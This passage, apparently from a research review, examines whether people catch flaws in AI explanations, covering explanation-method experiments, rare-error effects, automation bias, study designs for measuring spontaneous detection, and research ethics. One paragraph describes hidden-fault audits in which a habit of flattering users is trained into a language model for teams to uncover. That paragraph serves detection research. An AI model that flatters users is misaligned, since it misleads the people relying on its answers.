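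They then compared the explanations for the faulty and sound models. When an image had a visible tag, methods that highlight parts of the image picked out the tag for the faulty model, so an engineer who already suspected the tag could use them to confirm the suspicion. But these methods also tended to highlight the tag when the model was sound and ignored it, so the engineer could easily conclude that a sound model was faulty.

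If the engineer looked only at images without tags, the explanations had no tag to highlight. The researchers measured how similar the faulty and sound models' explanations were on these images, reasoning that a close match would give no cause for concern. For three of the four highlighting methods, the scores ran from 0.32 to 0.42, which is weak similarity by the paper's rule of thumb. So the explanations differed more than the paper's conclusion might suggest. This difference would be little help to the engineer, who has only the faulty model's explanations and doesn't know what a sound model's would look like.

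Adebayo and colleagues also ran an experiment with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers told only some of them about possible shortcuts. The table shows the median ratings.

| Explanation | Sound model, not told | Sound model, told | Faulty model, not told | Faulty model, told |
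|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, only the predictions | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Highlighted parts of the image | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Scores for concepts (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without being told what kind of flaw to look for, nobody clearly rejected the faulty model, whichever explanation they saw. Among those who were told, only people using TCAV clearly rejected it. TCAV scores how much a model's answer depends on a concept the user chooses, such as a striped pattern. It works well for checking a suspected flaw but poorly for finding one to suspect, because it only scores concepts the user thinks to test.

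The ratings of the sound model make the TCAV result less impressive. Telling people about shortcuts lowered their median rating of the faulty model from 3 to 2 and of the sound model from 4 to 3, so the gap stayed at one point. On these figures, the information made people stricter without helping them tell the models apart. The finding that only TCAV users rejected the faulty model could therefore be partly due to general suspicion. Medians on a five-point scale are crude, though, and analyzing the individual ratings might reveal an improvement that the medians hide.

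People who weren't told what kind of flaw to look for did slightly better than the paper's summary implies. Those shown highlighting or TCAV rated the faulty model a middling 3 and the sound one a 4, while those shown no explanation rated both a 4. The explanations seem to have created some doubt, but not enough to stop anyone from using a bad model.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanation methods may be able to detect unknown shortcuts after all, and proposes a way to compare them. Such a measure can show that an explanation contains a trace of the fault, but people might still overlook it. A good score would therefore justify an experiment with human readers but not replace it.

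These studies used image classifiers and price models, but most people now read chatbot text, where they may also not know what kind of flaw to look for.

### What each condition can prove

Researchers testing an explanation method can tell participants nothing about faults, tell them that there may be one, or tell them what kind it is. Each condition tests something different, and researchers can easily claim too much for a method if they test it in the most helpful one.

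| What people know | If they find the fault | If they miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about faults, and they have a task of their own | The explanation can make the fault noticeable in ordinary use | They may have missed it in the explanation, or never read the explanation |
| There may be a fault, of an unknown kind | The explanation can lead a searcher to something nobody named | The explanation isn't enough for a person who is looking |
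| The kind of fault | The explanation can confirm a suspicion | The explanation is unlikely to help anyone without that suspicion |

Each of these conclusions needs two comparisons to be reliable. One group should do the task without the explanation, since people may find the flaw anyway, as 12 of the students did with the snow. Another group should inspect a sound model, to show how often the explanation leads people to find a flaw that isn't there.

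Audits for hidden faults usually belong in the middle row. One group trains a fault into a language model, such as a habit of flattering users, and other teams try to identify it, knowing that something is wrong but not what. This tests discovery more fairly than telling the auditors to check for flattery, but it is also harder, because a team can find plenty of odd behavior in any language model and has to decide which oddity was planted.

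The auditors still have an advantage over a company that is about to release a model. They know that a fault exists, so they have a reason to keep looking after a day of finding nothing. The company doesn't know whether there is one, and at some point it has to stop. Including some models with no planted fault, and telling the teams that some have none, would make an audit more realistic and show how often the teams raise false alarms.

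A successful audit is also weak evidence that any particular explanation method helped if the teams could use several. They might have found the fault by questioning the model or reading its training data. To show that an explanation method helped, the organizers would have to withhold it from some teams and see whether those teams did worse.

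## Does a warning still work when errors are rare and experience has been good?

A warning probably helps less when errors are rare and the AI has worked well so far. In one small experiment with an automated aid, 80% of people who had only heard that it could fail missed its first failure, compared with 18% of those who had already seen it fail. Experiments on AI explanations rarely test this situation, because most include so many errors that participants soon see one.

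### How rare are errors in ordinary use?

Researchers plant many errors because with only a few, they would need far more participants or much longer sessions. Nahar and colleagues put fabrications in two-thirds of their answers, and half of Theta's answers were wrong. Even the AI in Vicente and Matute's experiments, which was more accurate than most, mislabeled 10 of 60 samples. Someone who notices one of these errors has good reason to look for others, and the sessions are too short for people to get used to an AI that is nearly always right. The same people might catch a smaller share of errors at home.

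Errors are usually less common in ordinary use, though the rate depends heavily on the task. Çelebi (2026), in *Study claims nearly 1 in 10 Google AI answers contain errors*, describes a study that found errors in nearly one in ten of Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that appear with search results. Google objected that the test questions may contain mistakes and do not reflect what people search for, according to hi-tech.ua's *Every tenth answer is a mistake*.

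The figures are quite different for other tasks. Twenty-two public broadcasters assessed more than 3,000 chatbot answers to news questions in June and July 2025, and DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* reports that 20% had major accuracy problems. For health questions, BMJ's *Substantial amount of medical information provided by popular chatbots inaccurate and incomplete* (2026) describes half of five chatbots' answers as "somewhat" or "highly" problematic, which can include answers that left something out. The human tutors in UK classrooms flagged factual errors in only 0.1% of the messages that LearnLM drafted.

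A user's own checks may not show how reliable a chatbot is, because its errors can come and go. In *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked several chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Many answers were reliable, but in a handful of cases a chatbot answered the same question inconsistently.

### Why people miss rare targets

The closest research on rarity concerns visual search, which means finding a target among other objects. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner reported in 2005 that people miss a larger share of targets when targets seldom appear, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which the share of missed targets rose from 10% to 30% or 40% when researchers changed only how often targets appeared. Professionals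 are affected too. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* mentions radiologists, airport screeners and drivers watching for hazards.

Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications, each between a condition with rare targets (1% to 30% of trials) and one in which targets appeared about half the time. When targets were rare, people became much less ready to say that one was present, by 1.8 standard deviations on average, but their ability to tell whether one was present did not reliably change. Smaller studies tended to find larger shifts, so the true average may be lower. A general warning often works by making people readier to flag things, so finding very few flaws could undo much of its effect.

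Immediate feedback makes the shift larger, probably because people who keep hearing that "absent" was correct learn how rare the targets are. Without feedback, the shift reverses in some tasks. For example, when people sort items one at a time and one category becomes rarer, they may start to include in it borderline cases that they would have left out before.

The visual-search experiments may exaggerate the effect of rarity on AI users, because these users seldom learn at once whether an answer was sound. Rarity could also have the opposite effect. Looking for a false sentence in a paragraph is much like visual search, but deciding whether a simplification is misleading is more like sorting. A student whose tutor almost never makes real mistakes might begin to object to harmless simplifications.

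*Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007) explains the misses differently. People who could correct their last response caught many of their own misses, which suggests that they had seen the target but answered too fast. Such hasty responses are unlikely to matter much in reading, where people don't press the same key hundreds of times.

Mind wandering is a more plausible problem for readers. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people look for a letter T among Ls in 1,420 displays. The T appeared in 10% of the displays for some people and 50% for others. After a quarter of the displays, the researchers asked whether people had been thinking about the search or about something else. People did worse when their minds had wandered, and in most of the analyses mind wandering accounted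 for most of the low-prevalence effect. But researchers can't randomly assign people to mind wandering, so boredom or tiredness might have caused both the wandering and the misses. A student's mind could easily wander in the same way while reading the thirtieth correct explanation in a row.

A particular kind of flaw can be rare even when flaws in general are not. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. An AI that gets one answer in ten wrong may make a particular error, such as confusing a p-value with the probability that a drug does nothing, only once in several thousand answers.

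The tendency to miss rare targets is hard to remove. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including having people search in pairs and forcing them to answer more slowly. Only inserting short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, improved detection of rare targets, but it also increased false alarms.

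### When most doubts turn out to be wrong

When errors are rare, a larger share of the explanations flagged by even an alert reader will also be false alarms. Suppose a warned reader flags 60% of flawed explanations and 10% of sound ones, however common errors are. The table shows what that reader would flag in 1,000 explanations.

| Flawed explanations | Flawed ones flagged | Sound ones flagged | Flags that are right |
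|---|---|---|---|
| 500 (50%) | 300 | 50 | 300 of 350 (86%) |
| 100 (10%) | 60 | 90 | 60 of 150 (40%) |
| 20 (2%) | 12 | 98 | 12 of 110 (11%) |

The reader is equally good at spotting flaws in all three rows. But in an experiment where half of the explanations are flawed, nearly every doubt is justified. With a tutor that is wrong 2% of the time, about eight doubts in nine are mistaken. If each check takes five minutes, the reader spends about six minutes per flaw found in the top row and 46 minutes in the bottom row. With the more accurate tutor, nearly a third of such readers would find nothing wrong in their first ten checks and might reasonably conclude that checking was a waste of time.

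They could also respond by checking only when they feel surer that something is wrong, as people do in visual search. In the standard signal detection model, a reader who cuts false alarms from 10% to 3%, with the same ability to tell flawed explanations from sound ones, also catches about 36% of flaws instead of 60%. With the 2% tutor, that reader would make 69 fewer pointless checks and miss about five more flaws. That may be worthwhile for homework, but it probably isn't if the explanations concern drug doses.

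Time pressure at work adds to the problem. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) points out that double-checking can use up the hours that AI saves. It also cites a March 2026 paper on service workers, who failed to validate AI-generated content mainly because no one was paying attention to the errors. Rewarding people more for finding errors might help. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, unequal rewards improved people's detection of rare targets, though prevalence still affected performance more than reward did.

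### Hearing about a failure and seeing one

Research on automation covers the effect of a good track record, which the visual-search experiments mostly leave out. In the automation studies, participants supervise a machine that usually works, often while doing something else. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh found in 1993 that after about 20 minutes, people were substantially worse at noticing the machine's failures if its reliability stayed constant than if it varied. When monitoring was their only task, however, they noticed failures very efficiently in both cases.

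In *Monitoring an automated system for a single failure* (1996), Molloy and Parasuraman then tested the hardest case, a machine that fails only once. Some participants managed a simulated aircraft's course and fuel while an automated system handled the engines. They were worse at noticing the system's one failure than at noticing engine malfunctions when they controlled the engines manually. More of them caught the failure in the first ten minutes of the half-hour session than in the last ten. People who only had to watch the engines did equally well early and late, but a student with homework to finish is more like the participants who also had to manage course and fuel.

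None of this shows whether a warning would have helped. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey came closer in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, which compared people who had only heard that an aid could fail with people who had also seen it fail. They tested 24 engineering students and later excluded one. The students ran a simulated spacecraft life-support system with an aid that raised an alarm when something broke and suggested a diagnosis. They had already learned to find faults by hand.

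The researchers told all the students that the aid might fail and that they should cross-check it. In training, the aid missed two of the ten faults for half of the students, and the experimenter gave them feedback on how well they had detected the faults. For the other students, it caught all ten. In the 100-minute main session, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then missed the tenth.

| | Only heard that the aid could fail | Also saw it miss faults in training |
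|---|---|---|
| Overlooked the aid's first miss | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked its second miss | 22% | 18% |

The groups had only about ten people each, so the exact percentages mean little, but the difference on the first miss is too large to attribute to chance. By the second miss, the people who had only heard about failures had experienced one, and they did about as well as the others.

One reason seeing a failure works better than hearing about one may be that the warning doesn't include a failure rate. "The aid can fail" is consistent with one failure in five or one in a million, so people have to estimate the rate from experience. A textbook method for estimating a rate from few cases is to add one to the number of failures and two to the number of cases, then divide. By the time of the first miss in the main session, one group had seen no missed faults in 19, which gives an estimate of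 5%. The other had seen two in 19, which gives 14%. The second group therefore had much more reason to take the warning seriously, although both groups had heard the same one.

Seeing a failure also shows people what one looks like. The students whose aid had failed in training had practiced noticing a fault without an alarm and had received feedback on it. Their advantage may come partly from skill and not only from distrust, and the experiment can't separate the two.

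Seeing the aid miss faults did not make the students check its diagnoses more carefully. At the end of the session, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, and 74% of the students followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, people who had seen wrong diagnoses checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but paid no more attention to faults that the aid might miss. Similarly, a student who catches the statistics tutor in an arithmetic slip may start to check its sums but still trust its definitions.

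A larger study supports the idea that seeing a relevant failure helps. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey trained 88 engineering students on a similar simulation and warned all of them to cross-check every diagnosis the aid gave. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end, nine of the 44 students who had never seen it fail followed it, compared with two of the 44 who had seen a wrong diagnosis at the start.

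An early failure reduced the mistakes without eliminating them. Parasuraman and Manzey's review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* states that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's advice instead of checking for oneself. These results are consistent with that claim if "prevent" means "eliminate", but seem to conflict with it if "prevent" means "reduce". Checking doesn't guarantee success either, since five of the 11 students who followed the wrong diagnosis had looked at all the readings that contradicted it. Four of those five seem not to have taken in what they saw.

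### Errors that users do see

Seeing an AI tool fail also affects whether people want to use it. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, an experiment presented in April 2026, Anthis, Cha and colleagues showed 577 American adults an AI tool's attempts to draw ten diagrams. The tool got one, three or five of them wrong, failing on the simplest diagrams for some people and on the most complex for others.

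Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a reward of $0.50 for each diagram it drew correctly. The computer picked a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid the price and used the tool. Under this rule, people do best by bidding exactly what they think the chance is worth.

| Errors seen in ten attempts | Average bid | Value of the chance if the tool kept the same success rate |
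|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.27 | $0.45 |
| 3 | $0.24 | $0.35 |
| 5 | $0.21 | $0.25 |

Bids fell by only six cents in all as errors increased, while the value in the last column fell by 20. Participants had to write the tool's instructions themselves, so they may have bid less to allow for the effort or for their own mistakes. That could explain why the bids were low, but less clearly why they changed so little with the number of errors.

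Anthis and colleagues found that average bids were $0.23 after failures on easy diagrams and $0.25 after failures on hard ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. They had expected easy failures to put people off more, since a tool that fails at something simple seems unpredictable. A silly mistake may be no better than a subtle one at making people cautious. But the bids measured willingness to use the tool, and people can keep using a tool while checking it more carefully.

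The experiment also made every error obvious and gave people a summary of the results, but users of an AI explanation learn only from the errors they notice. Suppose a statistics tutor gets 10% of its answers wrong and a student notices 15% of the errors, roughly the rate at which Li's learners reported them. In 100 answers, the student will notice one or two errors and may conclude that the tutor is right more than 98% of the time. In the spacecraft simulation, a fault that nobody noticed eventually pushed the readings out of range. A false definition of a p-value has no such visible effect, so the student may never have the experience that made Bahner's participants more careful.

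### Notices that people have seen hundreds of times

Habituation is the weakening of a response to something that keeps recurring without consequence. It may lead regular chatbot users to stop noticing a standing disclaimer altogether. Changing the disclaimer's color or position might fix that for a while.

The user may also keep seeing the notice but learn that it is uninformative. A disclaimer shown beside every answer gives no reason to doubt one answer more than another, and changing how it looks can't fix that.

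Researchers don't seem to have measured how a chatbot disclaimer's effect changes over weeks of use. Nahar and colleagues showed their tag on 18 answers in one sitting, and Vicente and Matute gave their warning before the task began. The medical students in Kıyak's trial may have seen ChatGPT's disclaimer many times before, which might help explain why it had no detectable effect on them, but the trial did not test this.

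Reichenbach and colleagues describe how good experience could lead a person to check less. Each correct answer increases trust, which makes the next check seem less necessary. If the person skips it and nothing goes wrong, skipping becomes more attractive. They compare this to what other researchers have called "learned carelessness".

Their results support only part of this account. Among students whose aid kept working, trust rose over the first three half-hour blocks, but checking did not decline significantly. About as many students followed the wrong diagnosis after 20 correct ones (5 of 44) as after five (6 of 44). However, the participants were paid and had just been told to check every diagnosis, and the longest session lasted two hours. A student who uses the same tutor for a year has far more time to become careless, and usually nobody repeats the instruction.

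A notice that appeared only beside doubtful answers would be more informative. But if the software placing the notices were no better than the warned reader at telling flawed explanations from sound ones, most of them would be false alarms when errors were rare, and the student might soon ignore them too.

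## How can a study measure spontaneous noticing without giving the game away?

A study can measure spontaneous noticing by recording what people do with a flawed explanation and leaving all questions about errors until the end. Asking "Did you see an error?" forewarns participants that there may have been one, and they may then think back over the explanation and find a flaw they had missed. Less direct measures avoid this problem but reveal less about what the person was thinking.

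### Watching what people do

A study gives the least away when it measures whether people act on the flaw. Suppose a homework question asks how likely it is that a drug does nothing, given a p-value of 0.03. A student who writes "3%" has probably relied on the statistics tutor's false sentence, but may have doubted it and had no better answer. A student who writes that a p-value can't answer the question may have caught the flaw, or may have already known the definition and skipped the explanation. Comparing these students with others who got a sound explanation shows how much harm the flaw did, but not how many people noticed it.

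Software can also log whether students copy the tutor's words or open a textbook. Opening the textbook seconds after the false sentence appears suggests doubt, especially if students who see a correct version rarely do it. But a student who spots the flaw from memory doesn't need to open the textbook, and one who often returns to the tutor's answer may be relying on it rather than checking it, as in the study that logged mouse and keyboard activity.

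Reading time and eye movements reflect what happens in the reader's mind more directly. Kim et al. (2018) tracked the eyes of beginning readers because the method doesn't draw a child's attention to the inconsistencies in a text. But it is hard to know whether a reader who slows down has noticed anything.

*Validation of illustrated texts* (Frick and Schüler, 2026) describes two experiments by Singer and colleagues that used the same short stories. In one, people read more slowly when a sentence contradicted something earlier. In the other, people judged whether each sentence fit the story so far, and they accepted nearly half of the contradictory ones as consistent. Frick and Schüler repeated the judging task three times, sometimes adding pictures, and found that people missed at least 40% of the contradictions each time. They conclude that slower reading doesn't necessarily mean a reader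 is aware of a problem.

Grammatical errors produced a different result. Staub, Wolf and Dillon (2026), in *Agreement Errors Disrupt Eye Movements in Reading Only When They Are Detected*, showed people sentences such as "The editor of the magazines are reviewing the articles before publication" and asked after each one, "Was there anything wrong with that sentence?" They also included 100 ordinary sentences followed by comprehension questions, so readers never knew which kind of question was coming. Readers accepted most of the ungrammatical sentences, and when they did, their eyes slowed only slightly, no more than an unexpected verb would explain. When they rejected a sentence, their eye movements were clearly disrupted.

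The two sets of results may be compatible. Singer and colleagues measured slowing and awareness in separate experiments, so the readers who noticed a contradiction could have produced most of the average slowing. Readers may also handle grammar differently from meaning. Either way, reading times are better suited to comparing groups than to deciding whether a particular student noticed a particular flaw. A student can also slow down at a sentence about p-values because p-values are hard.

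### Waiting for people to speak up

Researchers can ask people to think aloud, or to explain their answers, and count any objections they raise. Choice-blindness experiments, like the one with the swapped lineup photographs, show what this method detects. In *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) had 32 people choose the more attractive of two faces and sometimes type their reasons. Five times per person, the screen showed the face they had not chosen. People objected to 27 of the 160 swapped faces and to none of the unswapped ones, so unprompted objections are trustworthy when they occur, at least in this task.

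Silence is much harder to interpret. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025), 41 people chose between photographs and explained their choices aloud, and the researchers swapped eight of each person's choices. People objected to 56% of the swaps at the time. Ten people never objected, but when they were later asked to pick out the swapped pairs from the full set, they found an average of 6.7 out of eight. Nine of those ten said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. People's pupils, which widen with surprise, also widened on average at swaps they did not object to.

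People who pick out the swaps afterwards may not have noticed them at the time, because anyone who remembers choosing one photograph and explaining another can work out later what happened. Before revealing the swaps, the researchers asked participants if they had noticed anything special, and 30 of the 41 mentioned the changed pictures, which is better evidence that they had noticed. Students may also stay silent about an odd sentence from a tutor because they take it to be part of the lesson or assume that the mistake is their own.

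A report button like the one in the study by Li and colleagues makes it easier to speak up, but people can also infer from it that there may be something to report. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down icons that many chatbots already have, with a box for comments, would reveal less. Students would probably use these less, so the number of reports would underestimate how many people noticed.

### Questions that narrow step by step

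After the task, researchers can ask broad questions, then more pointed ones. *To Intervene or Not to Intervene*, a 2025 study of bystanders, used such an interview after a staged party where participants could see warning signs of a sexual assault. Interviewers first asked what people thought of the experiment. If a person didn't bring up the behavior, the interviewer said that others had raised concerns about something awkward in the room and asked whether the person had noticed it. Interviewers also asked those who had noticed whether they had acted, and why. The answers separated people who missed the signs from people who saw them and did nothing.

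Participants' answers depend heavily on how much the question reveals. In the experiment by Taya and colleagues, 37.5% of participants objected to at least one swap during the task. The figure rose to 75% after they were asked about problems with the task. The researchers then told participants that one group had seen swapped faces and another had not, and asked which group they had been in. By this point, 81% said they had seen swaps. Everyone had seen them, so the study can't show how many people would have said this without seeing any.

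For the statistics tutor, the questions might be:

1. What did you think of the tutor?
2. Was anything in its explanation surprising or hard to follow?
3. Did anything in it seem wrong? If so, what?
4. Some students saw an explanation with a false statement in it. Do you think you did, and what was it?

The software should save each answer before showing the next question, so that nobody can add to it later. An answer should count as detection only if it identifies the planted flaw, since a student who writes "the math seemed off" may be guessing. Four questions are probably enough. Winograd and Johnston asked children as many as ten, and some became impatient at hearing basically the same question again. Three of the ten questions prompted no reports of errors.

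People don't always answer such questions honestly or fully. Blackhart, Brown and colleagues (2012), in *Assessing the Adequacy of Postexperimental Inquiries in Deception Research*, found that participants were often unwilling to admit they had been suspicious. Offering a reward and asking on a computer helped modestly. Online, many people write nothing useful, so a blank box is weak evidence that someone noticed nothing. In *Moral echoes*, a 2026 study of responses to music, only 26 people seriously tried to guess the experiment's purpose, and the rest left the box blank or wrote things like "N/A" and "Thank you".

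People may also overclaim, deciding after the fact that they had been suspicious all along. The preprint *No evidence that post-experiment beliefs about deception cause participants to overreport suspicion* is reassuring. But according to an article from the Association for Psychological Science, researchers have used questions about suspicion for decades without testing experimentally whether they work.

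### Why each person gives one clean observation

If a session contains several flaws, someone who notices the first reads the rest as a forewarned reader. Thirty people with four flaws each would give 120 observations, but those made after a person first notices a flaw would not measure spontaneous noticing. In the experiment by Taya and colleagues, only two of the 32 participants objected to the first swap, and people who had already caught one were more likely to catch later ones. This is probably partly because observant people catch more swaps throughout. In the photograph experiment, however, the odds that a person would object nearly doubled with each further swap.

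Showing each participant several flaws also makes the results easier to misreport. Taya's participants objected to 17% of the swaps, but 37.5% of the participants objected at least once. If a tutor makes five mistakes, a student has five chances to notice one, so reporting only the share of students who noticed any mistake makes detection look better than it is.

Research on inattentional blindness, the failure to see something obvious while concentrating on something else, has the same problem. Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2025) dealt with it in *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* by recruiting about 25,000 people for five experiments and giving each person a single critical trial. People judged which arm of a cross was longer, and on the last trial an extra shape appeared for some of them. The researchers then asked participants whether they had noticed anything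 unusual.

Some people were shown no extra shape but got the same question. In the fifth experiment, 7.2% of them said they had noticed something, compared with 71% of people who were shown a shape. Researchers need that 7.2% to estimate how many of the other reports were spurious. The viewers who saw only real clips served the same purpose in the deepfake experiment.

Nartker and colleagues also found that people tended to deny noticing. In their first experiment, they told everyone that a line had appeared and asked which side it was on. Of those who had just said they noticed nothing, 64% chose the correct side. That would happen if about 27% of them knew the answer and the rest guessed. People may say "no" because they are unsure or worry that noticing the line will look like neglecting the task.

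This follow-up doesn't transfer well to written explanations, because a student who has to choose between a true and a false definition may first notice the problem while choosing. A person asked about a line that has vanished can't work out where it was.

Each person sees one flaw, but different people can see different flaws. If all the students see the p-value sentence, the study measures how noticeable that sentence is. With a dozen flaws, each shown to a twelfth of the students in every group, the result would generalize better to other AI explanations. The analysis would then have to allow for some flaws being much easier to spot than others.

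### A design for an AI tutor

Students log in to practice statistics and answer a few questions with the tutor's help. All the explanations are sound except possibly one, which appears after the student has had time to settle into the work. The researchers randomly assign each student to one of six groups.

| | Critical explanation is sound | Critical explanation is flawed |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of errors | Spurious reports from unwarned readers | Spontaneous detection |
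| General warning | Spurious reports after a warning | Forewarned detection |
| Instructed search | Spurious reports from people who are looking | Detection by people who are looking |

The sound and flawed explanations should differ by as few words as possible. The warning appears before the first explanation, and students without a warning see a message of the same length about something harmless, such as how to scroll. Students in the search groups are told to find *any* errors, since half of them will have none to find. If the tutor normally shows a disclaimer, every group should see it.

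All the students then answer the homework question, take a short test on the concept, and finally answer the four questions about the tutor. The test has to come before the questions about the tutor because those questions could lead students to rethink what they learned. Every group gets the same questions so that their answers are comparable, which they weren't in the deepfake experiment.

The test shows whether the flaw harmed learning. Students might have to pick the correct interpretation of a new p-value, phrased in words the tutor never used. If warned students notice more flaws but still learn the false definition as often as unwarned students, the warning has helped little. If warned students learn less than unwarned students when both groups get a sound explanation, the warning has done harm.

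The researchers also need to know whether the students could have recognized the flaw. Vision researchers often finish with a trial in which people do nothing but look. In *Does hunger promote the detection of foods?*, for example, participants stopped judging lines on the last trial and watched the whole screen, which showed whether they could see the object when it was no longer unexpected. Similarly, the tutor's researchers can show students the false sentence beside a correct one and ask which is right, and why. Half of those who don't know will guess correctly, so if 80% choose the right sentence, probably only about 60% know the answer.

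But students who have just read the false definition may have learned it, and would then fail the check because of the experiment. Giving the check to other students from the same course who haven't used the tutor would avoid this problem and show what share of students knew enough to catch the flaw. Researchers should also be wary of discarding the students who fail. If a warning affects who passes, the students who remain in each group will no longer be comparable.

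### How many people does it take?

Suppose that 15% of unwarned students detect the flaw, about the rate at which Li's learners reported errors, and that a warning doubles this to 30%. Researchers usually want 80% power, meaning that if the difference is real, four studies in five would find it. They also usually accept a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none. The number of people needed in each group is

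(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.15 × 0.85 + 0.30 × 0.70) ÷ (0.30 − 0.15)² ≈ 118.

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The middle bracket measures how much the two percentages would vary by chance, and the last term is the square of the difference between them. With six groups of 118, the study needs 708 students, each given one critical explanation.

Assuming that a general warning doubles detection is optimistic. The tag that Nahar and colleagues tested raised detection of minor fabrications by only seven points. The table shows how quickly the required sample size grows as the difference shrinks.

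| Detection without a warning | Detection with a warning | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 30% | 118 |
| 15% | 22% | 480 |
| 15% | 20% | 903 |

These figures cover only the hit rate. A warning improves discrimination if it widens the gap between how often students object to flawed explanations and how often they object to sound ones, so testing for this takes four groups instead of two. If 5% of students wrongly object to the sound explanation with or without a warning, the gap grows from 10 points to 25, and the study needs 151 people per group. If the warning also raises those false alarms to 10%, the gap grows only to 20 points, and the study needs 373 per group. These larger samples may be one reason so many experiments test only flawed material.

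### Warning people by accident

A recruitment notice titled "Can you spot AI mistakes?" would alert participants who are meant to be unwarned, but subtler leaks are more likely. A consent form may mention inaccurate AI output as a risk, or describe the study as an evaluation of the tutor. A bonus for "accuracy" may also alert them. Researchers can check for this by asking a few people to read the notice and the form and guess what the study is about.

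People who take paid online studies bring their own expectations. Many have met trick questions meant to catch careless participants, and some have already taken part in experiments on AI errors and been debriefed. Frick and Schüler excluded anyone who had been in their related studies, but researchers can't easily exclude people who have been in other teams' experiments.

Trick questions create another problem. In *Careless Participants Are Essential for Our Phishing Study*, Matsuura, Hasegawa and colleagues gave 600 people on two online platforms a phishing test and several attention checks. One check looked like a question about information literacy but ended, after a long definition, with an instruction to select the third option. On one of the platforms, Prolific, about 41% of participants failed this check but gave honest answers elsewhere. Their accuracy in recognizing legitimate emails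 differed significantly from that of the people who passed.

Excluding people who skim would therefore remove many of the people most like the student hurrying through homework. Matsuura and colleagues also suspect that their checks made people more attentive than usual. For the tutor study, it would be better to put any such check after the last measure of noticing and to exclude only people whose answers are clearly nonsense.

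### Consent, concealment and debriefing

Unwarned participants can't know everything about the study when they agree to it. Many researchers distinguish leaving something out from saying something false. A consent form can truthfully say that the study is about how students use an AI tutor and that the researchers will explain its full purpose at the end. The promise of a later explanation may make some people suspicious, so every group should see it. Planting a false definition goes further than leaving something out, because the tutor tells students something untrue about a subject they are trying to learn.

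*Honesty in Human Subject Research* quotes the ethics code for American psychologists, which requires researchers to explain any deception as early as is feasible, "preferably at the conclusion of their participation", and to let participants withdraw their data. The article also argues that debriefing doesn't fully solve the problem, because nobody can consent to a deception after it has happened. An ethics board will therefore want to know why the study can't be done without concealment. Researchers studying spontaneous detection can answer that telling participants about the flaw would turn it into forewarned detection.

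The risks seem modest, but Oregon State University's *Research Involving Deception* lists shame, embarrassment and distrust of research among the possible harms. Researchers should tell students who missed the flaw that most people probably miss it too. They should also avoid planting errors in material that students will soon be tested on.

Testing and debriefing students in the same session is safer than testing them a week later. The later test would measure learning better, but it would leave students believing the false definition for a week, or for good if they never came back. Anyone who closes the browser early should get the correction by message.

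The correction should also replace the false definition with the true one, since naming the real passengers helped in the minibus experiment. Students can then answer one more question about p-values to show whether they still believe the false definition.

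## Which condition matches the way people really rely on AI?

Most everyday use of AI resembles the unprompted condition, in which people read an explanation for their own purposes and nobody mentions errors. A lawyer who has had training on AI mistakes is closer to a forewarned reader, and a paid reviewer is doing an instructed search. None of these matches is exact, partly because most real users already expect AI to make mistakes, and many say they check for them.

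### What people say about checking

Kelley and colleagues surveyed 1,503 American adults in May 2025, with a sample that matched census figures for age, income and region. Of these, 70% said generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, and only 2% said it never does. AI users and non-users gave similar answers.

The researchers also asked whether people check AI results, and if so, why and how. Of the 890 people who gave usable answers, 75% said they check at least sometimes, including 13% who said they always do. A quarter described comparing the results with other sources.

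These figures probably overstate how much people check. The question came right after others about how often AI makes mistakes and what kinds, so respondents had errors in mind when they described their habits. Checking also sounds more responsible than not checking. And some people meant that they looked over the grammar or tone, which wouldn't reveal a false definition of a p-value.

About 11% said they check when a result looks suspicious or contradicts something they know. They rely on spontaneous detection, because they have to notice a problem before they look anything up. Kelley and colleagues point out that this habit fails when the only errors are hard to spot. For example, a student who sees nothing odd in the statistics tutor's sentence about a 3% chance won't check it against the textbook.

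Other respondents decided whether to check based on what they were doing. They checked work for a client, or anything that might embarrass them if it was wrong, and some checked because their employers required it. They didn't bother when they used AI for fun. Some said that checking would defeat the purpose of a tool they used to save time, and others had checked at first but stopped as they came to trust the answers.

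### What browsing records and chat logs add

Records of behavior avoid the problems of self-report but have other gaps. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) analyzed the browsing of 900 American adults who had agreed to share it. In March 2025, they made 68,879 different Google searches, 12,593 of which produced an AI summary at the top of the results.

| What people did next | Page with an AI summary | Page without one |
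|---|---|---|
| Clicked a source in the summary | 1% of visits | – |
| Clicked an ordinary search result | 8% | 15% |
| Stopped browsing | 26% | 16% |

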